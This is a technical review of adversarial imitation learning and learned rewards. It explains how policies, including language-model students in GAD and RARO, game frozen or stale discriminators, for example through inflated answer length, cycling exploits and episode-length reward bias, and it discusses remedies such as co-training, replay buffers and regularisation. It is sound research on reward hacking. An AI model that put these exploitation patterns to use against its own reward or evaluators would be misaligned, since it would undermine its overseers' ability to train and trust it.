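*SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, gives the usual explanation that the policy can find states the classifier wrongly classifies as successes. The pushing result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a classifier trained with only random movements as negatives may also give the policy too little guidance.

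*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) offers clearer evidence, though from a reward model trained to predict observed rewards rather than from a discriminator. After the reward model was frozen, the predicted return rose far above anything the policy could achieve, while true performance collapsed. This happened with only one random seed, and the effect on average performance was not significant. The frozen model was good enough when the early data had already captured the true reward.

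Designers can also limit what the policy can do. *ASE* (2022) first trains a low-level policy to produce natural movements for a simulated character. A high-level policy then learns new tasks by choosing among those movements, with the frozen discriminator supplying part of its reward. In earlier work, policies had often exploited the quirks of a fixed discriminator. The low-level policy in *ASE* restricted the character's movements enough to largely eliminate this.

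### Frozen and co-trained discriminators in GAD

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, gives the most direct comparison for language models. It introduced GAD, a method in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The main teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which provides text but not its internal probabilities. The students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the demonstrations were the teacher's answers to 200,000 prompts.

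GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives each answer a score c, which can be any number. The discriminator trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the loss

−log σ(c(teacher's answer) − c(student's answer)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The value of σ is the estimated probability that the discriminator has correctly identified the teacher's answer in the pair. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 1, this probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. The student's reward is its own score c, which has no upper limit.

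The student writes eight answers to each prompt and trains on them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so only relative scores within a group matter. If the discriminator slightly overrates long answers and the eight answers differ in little else, the division makes that slight preference push the student towards length as strongly as a large one would.

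Chi and colleagues compared two designs:

| Stage | Frozen discriminator | Co-trained discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, one epoch | The student learns to copy the teacher's answers | The student does the same while the discriminator also trains |
| Next two epochs | The discriminator trains on answers from the fixed student | The student trains with GRPO and the discriminator keeps learning |
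| Afterwards | The student trains with GRPO against the fixed discriminator | None |

When the discriminator was frozen, the student began gaming the reward after about 300 steps. It wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that departed sharply from the teacher's patterns. The teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test prompts, and training cut off answers at 1,536 tokens. When the discriminator was trained alongside the student, Chi and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking over what they describe as thousands of steps.

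The co-trained run lasted about 2,400 steps, of which roughly 1,600 were adversarial training after the warm-up. That is still more than five times as long as the frozen design lasted before the student began gaming it.

The evidence of gaming is that the answers departed from the teacher's patterns and were several times too long, and that length is a clear failure for a student meant to imitate the teacher. Length alone is a weak test of whether the co-trained student avoided gaming, though, because co-trained students also wrote longer answers than the teacher. On the main test set, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 414 tokens, compared with 345 before any of this training and 320 after simply copying the teacher. Chi and colleagues say that GAD preserves the original model's answer lengths. This holds fairly well on the other three test sets, but on this one answers grew by a fifth.

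They also considered whether a student's answers had an acceptable length when choosing which saved version of it to report. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the reported lengths weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

Other measurements suggest the co-trained student did improve. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, gave the 7-billion-parameter student an average score of 50.8, compared with 49.2 for the copying student. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, so longer answers may have had an advantage. In nearly all comparisons, human judges also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and rejected them less than 30% of the time.

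The two discriminators differed in their training as well as in whether they were frozen. The frozen one spent two epochs learning to recognise a single unchanging student, so it may have come to rely on that student's peculiarities. A cleaner test would freeze the co-trained discriminator partway through a successful run and let the student continue. Still, the result is what we would expect from the mechanism, and the failure appeared quickly.

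Continuing to train the discriminator doesn't guarantee useful feedback either. When Chi and colleagues skipped the discriminator's warm-up, the final student scored 49.0, no better than simple copying. Researchers have since changed which student answers the discriminator trains on.

### AIRL's claim of a reusable reward

If a new policy could learn from a frozen reward, designers could train a different robot, or the same robot in a changed environment, without collecting new demonstrations. GAIL's ideal final reward doesn't allow this, because it is the same for every behaviour.

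Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed AIRL as a way to recover a portable reward. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from the expert's behaviour what reward the expert was pursuing. AIRL inserts the policy's known action probability, π(a | s), into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

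Training adjusts only f. When the policy matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but this requires exp f to equal the expert's action probability, so f still contains information about the expert that the final D does not.

Example:

At a junction, the expert and the trained policy both turn left 80% of the time and right 20%. D is 0.5 for both turns, but f is log 0.8 = −0.223 for left and log 0.2 = −1.609 for right. A new policy could therefore still learn from f that left is usually better.

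This version of f still describes what the expert does, but not why. If roadworks close the left turn, the expert's old preference for it doesn't show where the expert was going. The reason is hard to recover because many rewards explain the same demonstrations. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function of the state and s′ is the next state, leaves the best policy unchanged. This is called shaping. But in an environment that works differently, a shaped reward can favour the wrong policy.

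To separate the true reward from the shaping, Fu and colleagues wrote f as

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g stands for the reward and h absorbs the shaping. After training, the designers keep g and discard h. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
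- Any two states are linked by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can follow from a common state in one step.
- Training reaches the ideal solution.

The last condition is the same kind of assumption used in GAIL's theory. The proof does not cover a network that has only partly learned the reward or was never trained on some of the states.

In their main robotics test, Fu and colleagues learned g from a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the saved reward. The policy learned to turn around and crawl forwards on its hind legs, and it averaged 130.3 on the true reward. GAIL's original policy, moved to the damaged robot without retraining, scored −58.8. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. AIRL's reward had preserved the aim of moving forwards, but the policy trained on it scored less than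 half as much as the one trained on the true reward.

Making the reward depend only on the state lowered AIRL's score in ordinary imitation from 1,839.8 to 891.9 on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. Such a reward can't represent a goal that depends directly on the action.

### Later tests of retraining

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) wrote in *f-IRL* that the final reward from adversarial imitation in general, not just from GAIL, can't train a new policy from scratch. They tested several methods by freezing the learned reward, training a new policy on it in the same environment and measuring the true reward. On the half-cheetah, the policy trained on AIRL's reward got −3% of the expert's score, compared with 102% for their own method, f-IRL, and 96% for an older method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

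This is weak evidence against reusing AIRL's reward in particular. The original policy in Ni and colleagues' version of AIRL had reached only 19% of the expert's score, so there was little good behaviour for the reward to preserve. AIRL imitated the expert so badly on the other three tasks that Ni and colleagues didn't try retraining.

f-IRL also trains a discriminator, but doesn't use its output as the policy's reward. It uses the estimated density ratios to adjust a separate reward network, which is meant to remain valid after training. New policies trained on that network reached between 82% and 102% of the expert's score across four tasks. On the damaged ant, however, f-IRL scored 141.1, only a little more than the AIRL figure.

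In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in a well-tuned form of GAIL with 100 demonstrations per task. They froze the final reward and used it to train new policies in the environment the demonstrations came from. The new policy for the simulated ant got a negative score. On three other simulated robots, the new policies stopped improving well before they reached a good level.

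They attribute this to how GAIL trains. Older inverse reinforcement learning methods trained a policy to completion on every candidate reward, so the final reward had already been used to train a policy successfully. GAIL makes only a small policy update each round. By the end, its discriminator has to guide only a nearly trained policy, and it may no longer give useful rewards to an untrained one. A new policy starts by moving randomly, which puts it in the states where the final reward is least reliable.

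Sapora and colleagues' three main changes were to keep the trajectories of all past policies in the discriminator's training data, average the rewards of five discriminators trained alongside five policies, and occasionally restart a policy from scratch during training. With these changes, retraining worked much better, though it was still slow on some tasks.

Retraining can fail even if the new policy didn't game the reward. If the reward is nearly flat around the starting behaviour, the policy may get stuck there. The true score can be low in either case, so a low score isn't enough to tell which happened.

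Rewards learned from human preferences can fail in the same way. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a half-cheetah policy alongside a preference reward model, then froze the reward model and trained new policies on it. The more training the original policy received between rounds of data collection, the better it performed and the worse the new policies did. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model was trained on too many good movements and too few of the clumsy ones a new policy starts with. Adversarial imitation may have the same weakness, since its policy also behaves more and more like the expert as training continues.

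A reward that works in one retraining may still fail in a longer one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that its repaired rewards generally worked for new policies with different random seeds. But in a simulated blood-glucose task, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than were used to repair the reward.

Some researchers avoid adversarial training and fix the reward from the start. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) criticises co-trained discriminators for giving unstable rewards and proposes a fixed reward based on an energy function. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes a similar approach, SMP, in which a frozen diffusion model of the expert's actions rewards the policy for staying close to those actions. SMP's reward doesn't compare the expert with an old policy, so it doesn't go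 out of date as the policy changes, but it can still be inaccurate for unfamiliar actions.

### Comparison with fixed preference reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage grows with optimisation against fixed preference models. They used a language model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models to predict its labels. They then trained policies on the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

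The gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score relative to the starting policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. With a natural logarithm and positive β, R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero, the starting policy's score, at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

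A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't improve the gold score reached at a given distance from it. The penalty's effect resembled stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. GAD's training included such a penalty with a very small weight, 0.001.

Gao and colleagues study preference models, but they name discriminators as another kind of fixed proxy that is prone to over-optimisation. Neither kind of model is corrected once the policy moves beyond the data the model was trained on.

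Training a preference model on more comparisons can bring it closer to the judgements it is supposed to predict. If a discriminator sees more answers from the old policy before it is frozen, it gets better at telling that policy from the expert, but this may not help with the new policy, which may differ from the expert in other ways.

The available measurements also differ. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that even Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how dataset size affects the result. Chi and colleagues report roughly when the exploit appeared with GAD's frozen discriminator, but they give no comparable formula for predicting how long a policy can train against a frozen discriminator before exploiting it.

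## Does retraining the discriminator stop the exploitation?

Retraining the discriminator removes the reward for an exploit as long as the policy keeps using it. Once the policy stops, the exploit no longer appears in the discriminator's new training data, and the reward for it can rise again. The simplest remedy is to train the discriminator on the policy's old behaviour as well as its latest.

### How an exploit loses its reward

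If the policy finds a behaviour that the expert never shows but the discriminator scores too highly, reinforcement learning makes that behaviour more frequent. The next round's training data then contain more examples of it, all labelled 0. The ideal output for this behaviour is 0 however rarely the policy produces it, so retraining lowers its score until continuing it no longer increases the policy's reward.

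How quickly retraining corrects an exploit depends on how common the exploit is. If it appears in 1% of the policy's answers, a random sample of 256 answers has a 92% chance of including at least one example. At 0.1%, the chance is 23%. A rare exploit can therefore last longer, and although it affects fewer answers, it is still a serious problem if a single use does serious damage.

GAD's results fit the argument. The student gamed a frozen discriminator after about 300 steps but showed no sign of gaming one that kept learning.

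### How an exploit can come back

Once the policy abandons an exploit, neither the policy's new samples nor the expert's contain it. The loss then no longer depends on the discriminator's output for that behaviour, so training doesn't keep the output low. The output can change because the network uses the same weights for all inputs, and every update on other behaviour alters them. This tendency of networks to forget what they learned from data they no longer train on is called catastrophic forgetting.

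Example:

An expert uses behaviour A 60% of the time and behaviour B 40%. Behaviour C never appears in the demonstrations, but the discriminator outputs 0.9 for it whenever C is missing from its training data. The policy's samples in round 1 contain only A and B. While it trains against that round's discriminator, the policy tries C by chance and finds the high reward.

| Round | Policy's use of A / B / C | D for A / B / C | GAIL's reward for A / B / C | Divergence from the expert |
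|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.545 / 0.444 / 0.9 | 0.788 / 0.588 / 2.303 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 10% / 10% / 80% | 0.857 / 0.8 / 0 | 1.946 / 1.609 / 0 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 70% / 30% / 0% | 0.462 / 0.571 / 0.9 | 0.619 / 0.847 / 2.303 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 10% / 10% / 80% | 0.857 / 0.8 / 0 | 1.946 / 1.609 / 0 | 0.425 |

The discriminator corrects its error in round 2, and the policy returns to A and B. In round 3, C is missing from the data again and its score returns to 0.9. By round 4, the policy uses C as much as before. The last column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which falls almost to zero and then returns to its earlier peak.

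A real discriminator would probably forget over many updates instead of one, and it might not forget at all. The example also has only one exploit. With several, the policy could move from one to the next and return to the first after the discriminator had forgotten it.

### Cycling in RARO

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives the most direct report of this problem in language models. It introduced RARO, a method that uses questions and expert answers to train a language model to reason, without a program that checks whether an answer is right. The same model acts as both the policy and the discriminator, called the critic, and learns both roles by reinforcement learning. The critic reads an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, writes out its reasoning, and then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

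On mathematics problems, the rewards were:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is the expert's | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is the expert's | 0 | 1 |

RARO stores all the policy's past answers in a replay buffer. The critic trains on pairs drawn half from this buffer and half from the current batch. The policy trains only on new answers.

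Cai and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with known solutions, and tested it on 635 held-out problems. The policy solved 41.3% of them after full RARO training and 35.4% after training without the buffer. Of the five components they removed one at a time, the buffer made the largest difference. Without it, RARO did no better than supervised training on the expert's answers, which reached 35.7%.

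The training curves suggest why. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually defaulted to declaring ties. This can happen because, under the reward table, a critic that is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's gets a higher average reward by declaring a tie than by guessing. If every verdict is a tie, every policy answer gets a reward of 0.6, so the policy can't learn from the critic which answers are better.

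Cai and colleagues conclude that the policy was cycling through patterns that fooled the critic for a time. This is plausible, but the swings in the reward are indirect evidence. They don't show which patterns the policy used or whether it returned to any of them, and a critic that was learning badly for some other reason might produce similar swings.

The drop in accuracy is better established than its cause. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so the gap of 5.9 points is about 2.3 times the combined standard error if the two errors are independent. The standard errors reflect the choice of test problems, not the variation between training runs. Cai and colleagues report results from the saved version of each policy that did best on validation problems. If they did so here, the 35.4% may come from before the collapse, and the policy may have been worse by the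 end of training.

RARO needed old answers, but GAD's student trained for about 1,600 adversarial steps without them. This may be because RARO's policy and critic share a network, so every policy update also changes the critic and could speed up its forgetting. Another possible reason is that GAD's student had already learned to copy the teacher before the adversarial stage began. Cai and colleagues tested RARO with separate networks, which lowered accuracy to 39.4%, but they kept the buffer of old answers. Testing separate networks without the buffer would help show whether the shared network explains the difference.

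Even with the buffer, the rewards of both policy and critic oscillated when a 7-billion-parameter policy learned to write poems. The policy's score on validation prompts also oscillated, though it generally rose. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of these swings may reflect real ambiguity, since many styles of poem can be equally good.

### Training on old samples

In the example with three behaviours, a replay buffer would have prevented the second visit to C. Suppose that half of the policy samples used in round 3 come from that round and a quarter each from rounds 1 and 2. The mixture is then 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. Because the samples labelled 0 include C and the expert never uses it, the ideal discriminator output for C stays at 0. B still earns slightly more than A (0.847 compared with 0.788), as it should, because the policy is using B too little.

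Old samples also distort the reward. Suppose the policy now matches the expert exactly, with 60% A and 40% B, while the old half of the samples stays the same. The mixture is then 45% A, 35% B and 20% C. GAIL's reward becomes 0.847 for A and 0.762 for B, when both should be 0.693. The policy has an incentive to use A more often than the expert, because the discriminator is partly comparing the expert with an earlier policy.

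Ma and colleagues at Meta analysed this trade-off for GAD in September 2026. Their method, persistent negatives, replaces half of each discriminator batch with comparisons between the teacher's answers and older student answers. Their density-ratio theorem implies that the ideal score compares the teacher with the mix of student answers the discriminator trains on, so adding old answers changes the reward.

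They also give an example of forgetting. A student can answer a prompt correctly, invent facts or refuse to help. If an update shifts its mistakes from invented facts to refusals, a discriminator trained only on new answers gets little further evidence about invented facts. With persistent negatives, the total loss is

L = ½ L_new + ½ L_old

L_new is the loss on the new comparisons and L_old is the loss on the old ones. Neither can be negative, so L is at least half of L_old. If the discriminator starts to overrate invented facts again, L_old rises and training lowers their score. This works only while the pool contains examples of invented facts.

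Old samples can make the learned reward vary less from one training run to another, but they also bias it towards the past. The reward's average squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. If old samples reduce the variance from 0.5 to 0.3 and add a bias of 0.3, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.39. With a bias of 0.5, it rises to 0.55. Ma and colleagues prove that keeping old samples as negatives helps whenever the fall in variance exceeds the squared bias. Their proof assumes that a discriminator trained only on new answers is correct on average, which is doubtful for behaviour it has rarely been trained on.

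In their experiments, two students with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned from GPT-5 Chat's answers. Each ran with three random seeds, and GAD and persistent negatives started from the same warmed-up models and used the same discriminator batch size. Three other language models judged the results on four sets of prompts. Averaged over those sets, persistent negatives scored 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than GAD, depending on the student and the judge. Persistent negatives scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though these are not independent tests, because the judges scored the same answers.

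The gain is small in absolute terms, but so was GAD's advantage over copying the teacher. For the 7-billion-parameter student, that advantage was between 0.1 and 1.9 points, and under each judge persistent negatives added at least as much as GAD had.

As a more direct check for gaming, Ma and colleagues measured before each update how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's new answer. An accuracy below 50% means the discriminator was wrong more often than right, which might happen if the student had found an exploit. In one run of 748 updates, accuracy fell below 50% six times with GAD, with a low of 41.4%, and once with persistent negatives, at 46.1%.

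So even without old samples, GAD's discriminator rarely misjudged more than half of the answers, and its accuracy recovered each time. This supports the case for self-correction, but each method has only one run here, and the accuracy depends on the student as well as the discriminator. And an exploit confined to a small share of answers wouldn't push the accuracy below 50%.

The pool also held only 4,096 comparisons, or about 16 steps of training, whereas RARO's buffer kept everything. If a student stopped using an exploit and returned to it 100 steps later, the pool would no longer contain any examples from the first time. Unlimited storage, however, dilutes behaviour that appeared only briefly. If C made up 80% of the policy's behaviour in just one of 100 rounds, it would make up only 0.8% of the stored samples. If half of a batch of 256 came from storage, that half would contain about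 one example of C on average.

In simulated control tasks, Orsini and colleagues (2021) found that the discriminator should draw its policy samples from as large a buffer as possible. They measured how well the policies performed but not whether old exploits returned, so the benefit may have come from something other than preventing those exploits.

### When good discrimination gives a poor reward

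Retraining teaches the discriminator to distinguish the policy's answers from the expert's. But the reward also has to indicate which of its own answers the policy should produce more often, and the discriminator can get better at the first task without getting better at the second.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GAD's loss function contributes to the problem. The discriminator has to score the teacher's answer above each of the student's. For a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers get the same score.

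Example:

In one example, the discriminator gives the teacher's answer a score of 2 and two student answers an average score of 1. Its average loss is 0.313 if both student answers score 1, and 0.410 if they score 0 and 2. The discriminator can therefore reduce its loss by giving both student answers the same score, even if one is much better.

GRPO magnifies small differences between nearly equal scores, including differences caused by errors, because it divides by the scores' standard deviation. If two scores differ by 0.1, errors of just over 0.05 in opposite directions can reverse their order.

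Cui and colleagues measured how often this happened in a GAD run of 1,500 steps. They counted a group of eight answers as nearly flat if the spread of its scores was less than 15% of the overall spread at that step. About 8.5% of groups were nearly flat at the start and much the same proportion at the end, so further rounds of retraining had not reduced it. In another experiment, sampling twice as many answers for each prompt helped only a little.

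The proposed remedy, GRGC, adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss when the scores in a group are too close together or unevenly spaced. It then enlarges the bigger differences before the policy trains on them. This reduced the proportion of groups with nearly equal scores to below 2%, and each remaining group consisted of eight identical answers. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the average score from a language-model judge rose from 48.44 with GAD to 50.19 with GRGC.

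A penalty that spreads out the discriminator's scores should make the student less likely to follow random errors, but it does not make the discriminator's ranking correct. If the discriminator consistently overrates long answers, spreading out the scores could strengthen the push towards length. In the ideal solution, the student matches the teacher and every answer gets the same score, but the penalty still pushes the scores apart.

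A robotics experiment gives another example of an accurate discriminator that did not improve the policy. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter robot policy to put objects on a plate in simulation. In one early version, the discriminator separated the policy's behaviour from the teacher's with 99.8% accuracy, but the policy succeeded in only 25.4% of trials, compared with 26.2% before this training. Weakening the discriminator, which lowered its accuracy to between 70% and 80%, did not help either.

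A later version used a different reward formula, the last four batches of policy samples and only the robot's joint positions. It also made no progress until Zhu and Wang raised the policy's learning rate, after which it reached 68.8%. The policy's training seems to have limited this version as much as the reward did. The study covers one task and does not test whether the results vary between training runs.

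Its discriminator also had no information about the object, so retraining it on joint positions couldn't teach it where the object was. In one trial, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and removed it. This isn't clear evidence of gaming, though, because the teacher also sometimes succeeded and then lost that success, as did a policy trained on the teacher's own probabilities.

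### Smoothness constraints

Replay lowers the score of exploits the policy has already tried. A smoothness constraint prevents the discriminator's output from changing too sharply between similar inputs, so it can also limit the score of some exploits the policy has not tried.

Such constraints usually apply to the logit, h = log D − log(1 − D), which is 0 when D is 0.5. There are two common methods:

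- A gradient penalty adds a term such as λ(‖∇h‖ − 1)² to the discriminator's loss. ‖∇h‖ is the steepest rate at which h changes around an input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target rate of 1 is a common choice, and some systems use 0.
- Spectral normalisation divides each of the network's weight matrices by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. With suitable activation functions, h can then change by no more than 1 for each unit of distance between two inputs.

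Example:

The discriminator has learned a logit of −2 for a clumsy movement that the policy often makes. If the logit h changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a new movement 0.5 units away has a logit of at most −1.5, and GAIL's reward for it is at most 0.201. For a movement 5 units away, the logit could be as high as 3 and the reward as high as 3.049, more than four times the reward for faithful imitation.

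The constraint therefore protects well against exploitation close to the training data but poorly far from it. It can also keep the reward high for an exploit that closely resembles expert behaviour. If an expert movement has a logit of 0, an exploit at a distance of 0.1 must have a logit of at least −0.1. Its reward can't fall below 0.644, compared with 0.693 for the expert movement, however often the discriminator is retrained. This matters more when small differences in the discriminator's inputs have large effects on the true objective, as when a tiny difference in a joint angle may determine whether a robot drops a glass.

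The broadest comparison of these methods is still the 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, which varied more than 50 design choices across ten tasks, most of them locomotion or manipulation with a simulated hand. Each task had 11 demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues combined the choices at random, trained policies with each combination, and scored them on the environment's true reward. They compared options by how well each did in its better combinations, so that an option did not lose merely because the other settings were bad.

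Spectral normalisation did best overall. A gradient penalty came close, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. These last two are standard ways to prevent overfitting in ordinary machine learning and were not designed for adversarial training. On the four easiest tasks, the policies did very well without any of these restrictions, which are known as regularisation. Regularisation mattered more on harder tasks and with human demonstrations.

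Discriminators without a restriction on the network itself worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, which complicates the advice to keep the discriminator up to date. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the slow learning acts as regularisation. A discriminator that learns quickly corrects exploits sooner, but it may overfit to the latest samples. Limiting very large rewards, which would directly reduce the reward from an exploit, brought only small gains with GAIL's reward formula and none with the other two common formulas.

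In Zhu and Wang's robot study, continuing training with an added gradient penalty brought no clear benefit. The policy succeeded at some point in 69.1% of trials, compared with 68.8% before the extra training, but success at the end of the trial fell from 46.5% to 41.0%. These findings are from small networks on simulated robots and may not carry over to large models.

### Restricting the reward to familiar behaviour

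Another approach is to reduce the learned reward wherever behaviour is unlike the demonstrations. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues proposed this method, called SAIL, in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020). SAIL uses only the demonstrations to estimate the support of the expert's policy, which is the set of behaviours the expert might produce.

1. A network with random, fixed weights turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers.
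2. A second network learns to predict those numbers, using only the expert's pairs.
3. The prediction error, e, is usually small for pairs like the expert's and larger for unfamiliar ones.
4. The support score is exp(−σe), where σ sets how quickly the score falls. It is close to 1 for familiar pairs and close to 0 for unfamiliar ones.
5. The policy's reward is the support score multiplied by the discriminator's reward. In the version that Wang and colleagues generally found more robust, the discriminator's reward is simply D.

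Example:

A pair that the expert often produces has D = 0.5 and a support score of 0.95, so its reward is 0.475. An exploit has D = 0.9 but a support score of 0.05, so its reward is 0.045. Without the support score, the exploit would earn more than the expert's behaviour.

The support score never changes during training, so an exploit that scores low will still score low after the policy abandons it. In the example with three behaviours, C would keep a low reward in every round if its support score was low at the start.

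Wang and colleagues also prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows, SAIL's reward outside the expert's support shrinks at least as fast as the faster-shrinking of its two components. They assume that both components shrink there, and note that nobody had established how fast this happens for GAIL. In simulated control tasks, SAIL performed better and trained more stably than the methods it combines.

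But the support score also comes from a frozen network, which can score unfamiliar behaviour incorrectly. A policy could learn to produce pairs that both networks overrate. This is harder than exploiting one network, but training will never correct the support network's errors. Wang and colleagues found that rewards based on support estimation alone work badly when demonstrations are sparse, which is also when the discriminator is least reliable.

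SAIL also can't distinguish a harmful exploit from a good solution that is missing from the demonstrations, and it lowers the reward for both. This is acceptable if the aim is to copy the expert closely, but it is more of a problem if the policy has to recover from its own mistakes, because a skilled expert may never have demonstrated a recovery.

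## Can the policy exploit the form of the reward when the discriminator is accurate?

A policy can exploit the form of the reward if its actions affect how long an episode lasts. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, so it depends on the number of steps as well as on how expert-like each step is. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the policy has an incentive to prolong the episode. The alternative, log D, creates an incentive to end the episode early because it is never positive. This effect is called reward bias, and it remains even if every probability the discriminator outputs is correct.

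### Staying alive and ending early

Example:

A robot arm has to touch a block, and the episode ends when it does. The expert needs 10 steps. One policy moves like the expert, another hovers near the block forever, and a third knocks the block off the table at once, which also ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, their returns are:

| Behaviour | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
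|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the block after 10 steps, D = 0.5 | 6.63 | −6.63 | 0 |
| Hovers forever, D = 0.2 | 22.3 | −160.9 | −138.6 |
| Knocks the block off at once, D = 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −2.94 |

Under GAIL's reward, hovering earns more than three times as much as doing the task, and it remains the better choice until D for hovering falls below about 0.064. Under log D, knocking the block off brings less than half the total penalty of ten expert-like steps, and it remains the better choice as long as D for knocking it off is above 0.0013. Only the AIRL reward gives the expert-like run the highest total in this example.

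An accurate discriminator can produce these outputs. For example, D = 0.2 is correct when a movement is four times as common in the policy's behaviour as in the expert's.

The guarantee for an ideal discriminator doesn't rule out exploiting the form of the reward, because it assumes that episodes never end. With γ = 0.99, every policy then has a discounted length of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, and policies can differ only in their mix of states and actions. An episode that stops after 10 steps has a discounted length of 9.56. The discriminator compares the mix, but the policy can also raise its return by changing the episode length. GAIL's reward favours slowing down even for a policy that matches the expert perfectly, because each extra step at D = 0.5 adds to the return.

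### Why retraining does not remove the bias

Retraining the discriminator lowers the reward for behaviour the expert never shows, but a policy can prolong an episode partly by repeating things the expert does.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate this with a task that has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes straight from the start to the middle and on to the goal. The policy goes back to the start once before finishing. With natural logarithms, the optimal discriminator gives these rewards:

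| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of policy's moves | D | GAIL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.667 | 1.099 |

The move back correctly earns no reward, but it lets the policy collect the reward for the first move twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the direct route earns 1.78. The direct route would earn more only if the first move's reward were less than about 2% of the last move's.

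The policy might then loop forever. The first move would still make up half of each dataset, so its D would stay at 0.5, and looping would earn a total reward of 34.8. Going straight to the goal would earn more only if D for the last move were within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. An ideal discriminator would output exactly 1 because the policy no longer makes that move, but a trained network is unlikely to get that close to 1.

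Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, extend the argument to tasks of any length. They imagine a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward R for the expert's action in each state and nothing for any other action. A policy could copy the expert until the last step, then alternate between wrong and right actions without ever finishing. This policy earns more than the expert whenever the discount factor is above 0.618. For a 10-step task with a discount factor of 0.99, it earns 54.1R and the expert earns 9.6R.

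### A reward for the time after the episode

Reinforcement learning often treats the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the policy can never leave. Most implementations give this state a reward of zero, often implicitly. Zero is the lowest possible value of −log(1 − D) and the highest possible value of log D, so it isn't a neutral choice for either reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, DAC, learns the reward for the absorbing state instead. It adds the state to both the demonstrations and the policy's data, marked by one extra number that is 1 after the episode has ended and 0 before. The discriminator then scores it like any other state. The return from the last step T is

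R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γ^(t−T) r(s_a, ·)

where the sum runs from t = T + 1 to infinity, s_a is the absorbing state, and the dot means that the action there makes no difference. The sum equals γ r(s_a, ·)/(1 − γ), but Kostrikov and colleagues found training much less stable when they computed it directly than when the algorithm estimated it step by step.

In the block example, suppose D is 0.5 everywhere, including in the absorbing state. The 10-step run now earns 6.63 before it ends and 62.69 afterwards, for a total of 69.31 (the parts are rounded). A 20-step run earns the same total, so slowing down gains nothing. If the policy hovers, it reaches the absorbing state less often than the expert. The discriminator's output for that state then rises above 0.5, which increases the reward for finishing.

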